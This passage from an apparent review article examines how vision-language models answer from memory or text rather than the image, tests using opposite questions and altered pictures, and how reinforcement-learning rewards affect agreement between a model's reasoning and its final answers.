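Probes that compared the model's activations with and without the image did far better, reaching 97% in one case. This result is less impressive because the labels depend on how the model replied without the image. Detecting whether the model was about to say "I can't see an image" therefore gives a probe most of the information needed to predict the label.

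The labels also don't show that the model ignored the image. A model might guess "three" without seeing the photograph, then count three oranges when shown it. Because the two answers match, the model could be labelled "mirage-like" even though it counted. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are a rule of thumb and that their evidence is only correlational.

They suggest that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from the text and disregards the image. In the other, it builds up a false image internally and answers from that. To estimate how much the text helps, they calculate

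PHI = log P(right answer | question) − log P(right answer | "What is the answer?")

where PHI stands for Prior Harnessing Index. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question text made the right answer more probable. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the text alone made the right answer less probable, yet mirages still occurred. This fits the idea of false images, and if it is correct, better-written questions would prevent only the first kind. But a model can also give a confident wrong answer from the text without imagining anything, and nobody has yet tested the idea by changing the internal signals.

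Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show why such a test matters in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another, first with the photograph and then with a grey image of the same size. They also trained probes to read the correct direction from the model's internal activations. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | Photograph (%) | Grey image (%) | Probe (%) |
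|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.4 | 49.4 | 84.9 |
| Above or below | 58.5 | 59.6 | 94.1 |
| In front or behind | 31.4 | 45.1 | 77.2 |

The model uses the image to tell left from right. For above and below, neither the matching photograph nor a mismatched one makes any difference. The model strongly favours "above", and although the probe was most accurate on this distinction, Liao and colleagues conclude that it was detecting that bias rather than information from the image.

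For front and behind, the model does worse with the photograph than without it, because it picks up a real visual cue and interprets it backwards. Its mirage score for front and behind would be 144%, which could be mistaken for proof that it ignores the image. The same three patterns appeared across the fourteen models studied.

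## Consistent answers that are wrong

A model that reads a depth cue backwards, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B does, makes the same mistake repeatedly. If a tester asks it several related questions about one photograph, its answers may be consistent with each other and all be wrong. Checking for contradictions will not expose this error, so testers have to compare the answers with what the picture shows, preferably using a picture for which the usual answer is false.

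### Opposite questions about visual illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of the same size look different because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 classic illusions, including versions they had altered so that the well-known answer was no longer true. They asked two opposite questions about each figure, such as "Are the two circles the same size?" and "Are the two circles different sizes?" There are three possible outcomes:

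- Both answers are right.
- The answers are opposite, as they should be, but both are wrong. The researchers call this "coherent but wrong".
- The model gives the same reply to both questions. It contradicts itself, and exactly one answer is right.

| | Both right (%) | Opposite but both wrong (%) | Same reply to both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.2 | 31.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7 | 28.4 | 11.9 |
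| GPT-5-Mini | 55.0 | 34.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 48.1 | 37.1 | 14.8 |

The three Claude models gave opposite answers to the two questions in 86–89% of pairs, but both answers were wrong in 27–30% of all pairs. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions in 47% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from random answers.

GPT-5 is far more consistent than expected from its accuracy. It answered about 65% of single questions correctly (all the pairs in the first column plus half of those in the last). If its mistakes were independent, it would give opposite answers to only about 55% of the pairs, but it did for 92%. It apparently answers both questions from a single interpretation of the figure, even when that interpretation is wrong.

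A few of the "wrong" pairs may be defensible. For two of the 27 illusions, the question is whether there is a boundary between all adjacent regions, and the answer key lists "no" for the original figure. A model that takes "boundary" to mean the edge between two shades could reasonably answer "yes".

### Seeing an illusion or remembering it

The correct answer for the original Ebbinghaus figure is "the same size", which a model can have learned in training and can give without comparing the two central circles. In the altered figure, the central circles differ in size, so the memorized answer is wrong. But a model could also fail because it can't detect the difference, or because it tends to answer "the same" about any two shapes. Sun and colleagues therefore made versions of both figures without the surrounding circles. A model that detects the difference in these versions but misses it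 in the illusion is probably relying on the memorized answer.

The table shows how often models answered both opposite questions correctly.

| | Original illusion (%) | Altered illusion (%) | Plain original (%) | Plain altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 |

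GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both average 48.1% on the illusions, so a single accuracy score would make them look alike. But GPT-5 gets nearly all the originals right and nearly all the altered figures wrong, while Haiku does about equally well on both. GPT-5's accuracy drops between the original and altered versions by 87 points on the illusions and 44 points on the plain figures, so memory seems to explain much but not all of its failure. Qwen2.5-VL-3B does badly on altered figures even without the illusion, which suggests weak vision or a general preference for answering "the same".

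In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In another test, Sun and colleagues deleted the lines, kept the arrowheads and asked whether the two black lines were equal in length. GPT-5 treated the missing lines as equal every time. Similarly, the models tested by Asadi and colleagues coherently described images they had never received.

The researchers also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely only on what they could see. GPT-5's score on altered size illusions rose from 2% to 66%, and the researchers concluded that it can see the differences once it stops relying on memory. But its score on the originals fell from 98% to 14%, and a model that compared the circles accurately would get those right too. Its average over the two kinds of figure fell from about 50% to 40%. The instruction seems mainly to have made GPT-5 say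 "different" more often. Perhaps the illusion now fooled GPT-5 as it fools people, or perhaps GPT-5 took the instruction as a hint that someone had altered the figure.

The findings about the size of the alteration are less reliable. According to the study, GPT-5's accuracy on plain figures fell from 70% to 25% as the alteration grew, its accuracy on illusions stayed at 0–5%, and the gap between the two stayed at about 62 points. These three statements can't all be true. The drop on plain figures is also odd, because a larger alteration should be easier to see.

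### Equivalent questions about one photograph

ConVBench tests the same kind of coherence on photographs. Jing and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 along with ConVLM, a model trained for consistency. Each image has two logically equivalent questions, and the questions fall into six categories: actions, difficult counting, spatial relations, causes and intentions, common sense, and time. A vision-language model drafted most of the questions. People then checked every pair against the image and corrected or discarded the faulty ones.

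The benchmark reports how often both answers are right and how often they are "consistent", meaning both right or both wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from those scores.

| | Consistency (%) | Both right (%) | Both wrong (%) | Consistency expected from independent errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8 | 71.0 | 5.7 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.2 | 45.9 | 16.4 | 54 |
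| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 62.1 | 4.4 | 57.7 | 64 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-VL2-tiny have almost the same consistency, but Claude got both answers right about ten times as often. A model that answered every question wrongly would have a consistency of 100%. DeepSeek answered about 77% of individual questions wrongly, and a model with that error rate will often get both answers wrong by coincidence, so its consistency doesn't show that it misreads the images in a stable way.

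Two wrong answers can also contradict each other. Suppose a man stands alone in front of a mirror, and the questions are how many people are in the room and how many there are besides him. The right answers are one and none. A model that answers "two" to both contradicts itself, because two people besides the man would make three. ConVBench would still count these answers as consistent. This problem doesn't arise with strictly equivalent yes/no questions, where two wrong answers are always consistent with each other.

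DeepSeek's scores may partly reflect a formatting problem. In three of the six categories, it never got both answers in a pair right, while an older DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 24.4% across all six. If the software failed to recognise many of the newer model's replies and marked them wrong, pairs of unrecognised replies would have raised its consistency score.

### Remembered facts about familiar things

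The clearest cases of consistent but wrong answers involve things everyone knows. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of familiar subjects with one detail changed, such as a puma with five legs, an Adidas shoe with four stripes or a chessboard with an extra row. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures.

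The models averaged 17.05% accuracy on the main test, which covered seven subjects and consisted mostly of altered pictures. In 75.7% of cases, they gave the answer that memory or the surrounding pattern suggested. Accuracy was only 2.1% for animals with an extra leg.

The models did little better when asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", answering correctly for only 25.1% of the altered pictures. A model that counts four legs on the altered puma and then answers "yes" to this question is consistent, but both answers are wrong.

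Repeating the questions didn't expose the mistakes either. Over five runs, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer 93% of the time on average, but their accuracy was 18%. Their stated confidence averaged 91%.

Vo and colleagues then showed the original animal and the altered one side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs. The models correctly said "no" only 12% of the time. Since they usually said the numbers were the same, giving the same count for both pictures would rarely contradict that answer, as with the two bowls of oranges.

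People who saw each animal picture for two seconds counted the legs correctly in 94% of the altered ones, though this figure comes from only 16 participants. At a fifth of a second, accuracy fell to 50% and people gave the usual number of legs 34% of the time, so they too rely on what they expect when they have very little time to look.

In *CounterCount*, a more recent study with a better comparison, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. They tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly with multiple-choice questions and with extended reasoning switched off. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5%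 on the altered ones.

In about 77% of their mistakes on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. If they had simply miscounted, their wrong answers should have been spread more evenly. They also gave the usual number much more often when a part was missing (64–67% of the time) than when there was an extra one (22–36%). A warning that some images were altered raised average accuracy by only 4.3 points.

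Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied eleven open models and found that whether a model answers from the image or from memory depends on both how clear the image is and how strong the prior is. Blurring the image made the models rely on it less. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. The two results are compatible, since a model seems most likely to answer from memory when it easily recognises the subject but sees the altered part poorly.

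### Consistency from a constant answer

A model that gives the same answer to everything will also pass any test that only rewords the question.

*Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports a similar result for LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model. On questions from one X-ray collection, rewording changed the model's answer in only 1.5% of cases. In the other 98.5%, it gave the same answer when the X-ray was missing. Its accuracy was 82.6%, but answering "yes" to every question would have scored 81%. These results don't prove that the model ignored the X-rays, since removing them usually shifted its probabilities without changing the answer. But neither its consistency nor its accuracy is good evidence that it could read them.

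Across ten combinations of model and dataset, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the less a model's answers changed when questions were reworded, the more often it gave consistent answers that stayed the same without the image (a correlation of −.89). Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because only consistent answers can fall into that group. *PSF-Med* contains a similar example without this problem. MedGemma-27B changed its answers less often than the smaller MedGemma-4B when questions were reworded (9.4% against 18.2%), but it more often gave the same answer when a blank grey image replaced the X-ray (85.0% against 66.4%).

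Reliable understanding requires consistency, but a model can also be consistent because it always gives the same answer or relies on a strong prior. This is a serious limitation of Gu and colleagues' proposal to use VL-LCM where there is no answer key. If a model picks "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has, accepts "four" and firmly rejects every other number, it would score close to 1, and the method would keep its wrong answer as reliable.

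### What a test has to add

Adding opposite questions exposes a model that always says "yes", but to expose a model that answers from memory, the test needs an image whose true answer differs from the remembered one. With a picture of a five-legged dog, for example, the questions could be "Does this dog have four legs?" and "Does this dog have a number of legs other than four?"

| | First question reworded | The two opposite questions | Correct answers to the two |
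|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | consistent | contradictory | one |
| Answers from memory | consistent | consistent | none |
| Counts the legs correctly | consistent | consistent | both |

Unlike an image-free test, an altered image shows directly whether a model changes its answer when the correct answer changes. People need to check that the alteration is visible. Testing the model on a plain version, such as the circles without their surroundings, helps show whether a wrong answer comes from poor vision or reliance on memory.

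Scores on altered images are a poor guide to how often a model is wrong about ordinary photographs, where dogs nearly always have four legs and the remembered answer is usually right. The test also needs the normal pictures, because without them a model could pass by assuming that every picture has been altered, as GPT-5 may have done when told to ignore what it knew. A stricter test would pair each normal picture with its altered version and pass the model only if it answers both opposite questions correctly for each picture.

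## Effects of training and of stronger models

Equally accurate models can differ in consistency. Unlike comparisons between models, training experiments show how a single model's consistency changes as its accuracy improves, because researchers can test the same model before and after training. If consistency came with accuracy, developers could reward right answers and expect the contradictions to disappear.

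### Rewarding only the final answer

Many developers train models to reason by reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer. The model writes several responses to a question, software checks each final answer against a key, and training makes the successful responses more likely. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), each response gets a score called its advantage:

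advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose a model responds eight times to the question about the oranges, and two responses end with the right answer, "three". If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is .25 and the standard deviation is .43. The two responses with the right answer each get an advantage of 1.73, and the other six each get −.58. Training then raises the probability of everything in those two responses, including the reasoning.

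When training rewards only the final answer, a response can say that there are two oranges at the front and two behind, answer "three", which is correct, and earn as much as a response that counts correctly. A response that counts three oranges but then picks "four" loses as much as one that miscounts. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) reported this mismatch in a model they were training to choose the better of two answers. The model's reasoning sometimes favoured one answer while its verdict favoured the other.

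### Reasoning and answers that drift apart

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured the effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They started from a version that had already learned to write out its reasoning and trained it with GRPO on 9,200 questions about images and videos. They used two measures:

- Reasoning-answer agreement is the share of responses in which the final answer is consistent with the written reasoning, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.
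- Shuffling stability is the share of questions on which the model picks the same option again after the researchers reorder the options. The model keeps the image or video and its original written reasoning.

The researchers also trained a version with their own method, ACRE, which gives an extra reward when the model picks the right answer both before and after the options are shuffled. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images, and MMVU tests reasoning about videos. All figures are percentages.

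| | Agreement, MathVista | Agreement, MMVU | Shuffling stability, MMVU | Accuracy, MathVista | Accuracy, MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.3 | 31.4 | 68.0 | 61.3 |
| Reward for the answer only | 81.3 | 79.7 | 49.8 | 70.4 | 60.8 |
| ACRE | 87.5 | 82.8 | 74.6 | 71.5 | 65.6 |

On MathVista, answer-only training raised accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered agreement by 3.9. On MMVU, it lowered agreement without raising accuracy. Human experts who checked 50 responses per model on each test also found less agreement after answer-only training, but the difference was only three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU.

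Shuffling stability, by contrast, rose on all three video tests. Its low starting point is partly an artefact of the test. Written reasoning often ends with a line such as "so the answer is C", which becomes false when shuffling moves another option to C. A model that follows this reasoning and picks C then appears to have changed its answer. The increase may therefore reflect less reliance on letters rather than more coherent reasoning.

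ACRE trains directly on shuffled options, so its high stability is unsurprising. Its effect on agreement is more informative because the reward does not measure agreement. But on MMVU, ACRE only restored agreement to about its level before reinforcement learning.

### Right answers with reasoning that supports them

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, followed the drift during training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, including MMMU and MMMU-Pro. Another language model acted as judge. It identified the conclusion that the reasoning supported and compared it with the final answer. Their main measure, reliability-conditioned accuracy, counts only right answers that pass this check:

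reliability-conditioned accuracy = accuracy − share of answers that are right but inconsistent with the reasoning

When training rewarded only the final answer, accuracy rose from 51% to 54%. Reliability-conditioned accuracy peaked at 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps and fell to 47.4% by step 140. Right answers with mismatched reasoning rose from 2% to 6% of all responses, so accuracy must already have been about 53% when reliability-conditioned accuracy peaked. The later steps therefore added very little accuracy, while the reasoning became much less reliable.

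By the end of training, about 19% of all responses had reasoning that did not match the answer. Based on the published figures, roughly a third of these answers were right, compared with nearly 60% of the rest. A mismatch is therefore a useful sign that an answer may be wrong, though it does little to explain why.

Jia and colleagues compared several ways of rewarding the reasoning as well. In the best one, a judge ranks the correct responses to a question by the quality of their reasoning. If it ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last, A gains half a point of reward, D loses half a point, and B and C are unaffected.

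| | Accuracy (%) | Reliability-conditioned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| Reward for the answer only | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Added score for each reasoning step | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| Added score for each whole response | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Added ranking of right responses | 55.9 | 54.7 |

Ranking produced the best result on both measures, so accuracy can improve without the drift. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, received only the text, so it could reward a response for being coherent and complete but could not check whether the bowl held three oranges. A clear description of something that isn't in the image could therefore rank highly if it led to the right answer.

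### How general the drift is

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. GPT-5 judged about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training. Mismatches persisted throughout and often became more common. They were less frequent on perception questions than on mathematics and puzzles, which take more steps.

These rates are not directly comparable with those of Jia and colleagues, because Cao and colleagues also count a response as inconsistent if its reasoning reaches no identifiable conclusion. That may explain why the smallest model had a mismatch rate of 100% on one puzzle test, since its reasoning may have reached no conclusion that could contradict its answers.

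When a model's reasoning and final answer disagree, the two are not equally reliable, but studies differ on which is right more often, so users have no general rule for choosing between them. Cao and colleagues found that the final answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. Huang and colleagues found the reverse in another model, Video-R1-7B, on MMVU. In 18.4% of its responses the reasoning was right and the answer wrong, while 2.5% had flawed reasoning and a right answer.

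Cao and colleagues then added a reward for reasoning that supports the answer. Mismatches between reasoning and answer became less common in 17 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy rose in 15, usually by a percentage point or two at most. Fewer mismatches did not always lead to higher accuracy. On one set of puzzles, Qwen2-VL-7B's mismatch rate fell from 16.5% to 5.3%, but its accuracy stayed at 26.7%.

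All of this concerns agreement within one response. A model could explain each answer properly and still contradict itself when the next question is worded differently, so training for consistency across questions needs a different reward or penalty.

### A penalty for broken implications

Tascon-Morales and colleagues built such a penalty in 2023, before most developers used reinforcement learning for this purpose. Suppose that one statement implies another, as "there is a dalmatian" implies "there is a dog". If the model gives the first a probability of π₁ and the second π₂, the penalty is

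L = −(1 − π₂) log(1 − π₁) − π₁ log π₂

It is large when the model is confident about the dalmatian but doubts the dog. With natural logarithms:

| π₁ (dalmatian) | π₂ (dog) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| .90 | .20 | 3.29 |
| .90 | .95 | 0.16 |
| .10 | .20 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the model gives both statements a low probability, so the penalty is small even if the photograph shows a dalmatian. Because the penalty measures contradictions, not errors, the researchers added it to the ordinary training loss, which rewards right answers. A weight, λ, sets the strength of the penalty.

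For LXMERT, one of the two older models tested on everyday photographs, consistency rose from 76.2% to 78.8%, while accuracy barely changed, from 75.1% to 75.2%. On images of the retina, where the logical relations were already known, a different model improved more, from 90.0% to 95.8% in consistency and from 81.2% to 83.6% in accuracy.

Raising λ further kept increasing consistency, but accuracy eventually declined. A model trained strongly to avoid contradictions can do so by giving wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

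The size of the improvement for LXMERT is uncertain. Tascon-Morales and colleagues also report that training corrected 4,553 of 5,771 inconsistencies and introduced 1,562 new ones. Those changes would cut the number of inconsistencies by about half, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 2.5 points from 76.2%. The counts may come from a different setting of λ or a different set of pairs.

### Rewarding agreement between equivalent questions

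ConVLM, the model that Jing and colleagues introduced with ConVBench, uses reinforcement learning instead. GPT-4.1 wrote pairs of logically equivalent questions about 5,000 photographs, along with reference answers. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with

reward = correctness + 0.5 × agreement

A pair of answers earns the agreement reward if both match the references or both differ from them. In one experiment, the researchers removed the correctness reward. The table also includes accuracy on V*, the test of small visual details, which does not use paired questions. All figures are percentages.

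| | Consistency | Both right | V* accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
| Agreement reward only | 67.1 | 61.7 | 75.5 |
| Both rewards | 69.3 | 64.4 | 80.2 |
| Both rewards, different training questions | 49.9 | 41.7 | 75.4 |
| Supervised training on the reference answers | 72.6 | 67.0 | 57.7 |

For questions with two possible answers, the software uses the reference answers only to determine which answers belong together, so they mostly don't reward correctness. If both of GPT-4.1's reference answers in a pair were wrong, a model that got both right would still earn the reward, because both its answers would differ from the references.

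Rewarding agreement can still raise accuracy if the model is right more than half the time. Suppose it answers the second question in a pair correctly with probability *q*. A right answer to the first question then gets an average agreement reward of *q*, and a wrong one gets 1 − *q*. Right answers therefore get more reward when *q* is above one half. If *q* is below one half, the reward would push the model towards being consistently wrong.

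Based on the published scores, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered about 62% of single questions correctly before training and 78% after training on agreement alone. The share of pairs with two wrong answers fell from 8.7% to 5.4%, so the model did not become more consistent by getting both questions wrong more often.

### How much the agreement reward contributed

The starting consistency of 41.9% was unusually low. A model with 62% accuracy and independent mistakes would have a consistency of about 53%. The model may have been much better at one question in each pair than at the other. Most pairs combine a yes/no question with a choice between two options, and the scores would fit an accuracy of about 86% on one and 39% on the other.

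Guessing between two options gives 50%, so an accuracy of 39% would suggest trouble with the answer format. The software matches text, so it could reject "away" where the key has "option B". Part of the improvement may come from learning how to state the answer. After training on agreement alone, the model's consistency was 67.1%, close to the 66% expected from its new accuracy.

The training questions also mattered more than either reward. When the researchers replaced them with 5,000 examples from another dataset, consistency reached only 49.9%, though V* accuracy still rose by 11 points. The original questions, written by GPT-4.1, probably resemble those in ConVBench, most of which were also drafted by a vision-language model.

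Supervised training to reproduce the reference answers gave higher consistency than ConVLM, even though supervised training used no agreement reward. So a separate reward is not essential if the training data already contain equivalent questions with matching answers. But supervised training lowered V* accuracy by 6.7 points, while reinforcement learning raised it, so the gain in consistency did not come with better vision in general.

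Jing and colleagues do not report a run with the correctness reward alone. They only reduced the weight on agreement from 0.5 to 0.3, which lowered consistency by 1.9 points and the share of pairs with both answers right by 4.2 points. Such a run would show whether rewarding right answers on the same pairs is enough to produce consistency.

### Stronger models on paired tests

The newest closed models on ConVBench are from 2025. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, consistency rose from 62.2% to 71.2%, and the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 45.9% to 59.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.0% and 70.8% on the same two measures. Among these models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, as expected from their lower error rates.

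A search of recent papers found no scores for the leading models of 2026 on NaturalBench or on HallusionBench, which pairs original images with edited ones. The models' developers may have published scores elsewhere.

The gap between accuracy and group accuracy should shrink as models become more accurate, even if they reason no more coherently than their predecessors. If mistakes are independent, the gap peaks at 47 points when accuracy is about 63%. It would be 31 points at 86%, the accuracy of o3, the strongest model in the 2025 NaturalBench table, and about 14 points at 95%. A smaller gap would make a model more useful, but it would be evidence of greater coherence only if group accuracy rose above the level expected from accuracy alone.

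The closest available result for a 2026 model comes from Alzahrani and colleagues' pairs of normal and altered pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on nearly all the normal pictures but on fewer than half of the altered ones, so it must have got both right in 44.4% to 47.5% of the pairs. Its joint score was therefore low despite its high accuracy on normal pictures. However, the researchers had switched off extended reasoning, and the altered pictures were designed to contradict what models have learned.

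For other tests, the evidence covers only models well below the frontier. Gu and colleagues ran the option-by-option test only on open models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the experiments on whether a model's reasoning agrees with its answer used models with 2 to 7 billion. Jia and colleagues found fewer mismatches in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 3-billion-parameter one, but mismatches increased in both during answer-only training. Two small models are not enough to show whether this increase disappears in much larger ones.

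### Stability inside larger models

Shi, Li and colleagues examined whether larger models are more stable internally in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (November 2026). They tested 15 open models on 19,452 facts about plants, animals and landmarks. They turned each fact into a four-option question, then reworded or translated it, reordered its options, or paired it with a closer or more distant photograph.

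Their margin retention score measures how well a model keeps its preference for its original answer after such a change. Suppose the model initially scores "Canada" four points above "Norway" as the location of a windmill. If the internal changes caused by a new photograph would reduce that lead by one point, the loss is a quarter of the lead, and the score is 1 / (1 + .25), or .80. The researchers average the loss over several layers of the model.

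The second measure, support-structure stability, applies only to questions the model originally answered correctly. It compares the internal activity that favours the right answer over its closest rival before and after the change. A score of 1 means this activity keeps the same pattern and strength.

| | Accuracy | Margin retention | Support-structure stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | .659 | .770 | .913 |
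| InternVL3.5-38B | .870 | .967 | .930 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | .681 | .890 | .911 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | .838 | .870 | .868 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | .868 | .946 | .901 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | .894 | .927 | .921 |

The largest InternVL model was better than the smallest on all three measures. In the Qwen family, accuracy rose by almost 16 points between the two smallest models shown, while both measures of stability fell. Correlations calculated from the published averages for all 15 models are about .57 between accuracy and margin retention and .10 between accuracy and support-structure stability. The .57 is close to the correlation of .54 between accuracy and VL-LCM on MMMU for Gu and colleagues' models, and it is similarly imprecise because there are so few models.

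Internal stability helps predict whether a correct answer will stay correct when the image is altered. Shi and colleagues matched cases with equal model confidence, then altered the images at random several times. The answers remained correct throughout in 97.7% of cases with high support-structure stability, compared with 89.3% of cases with low stability.

But a less stable internal state does not always change the answer, so neither measure shows how often a model contradicts itself. Both also require access to the model's internal calculations, so outside researchers can't apply them to closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Those researchers could still compare the models' answers to related questions.
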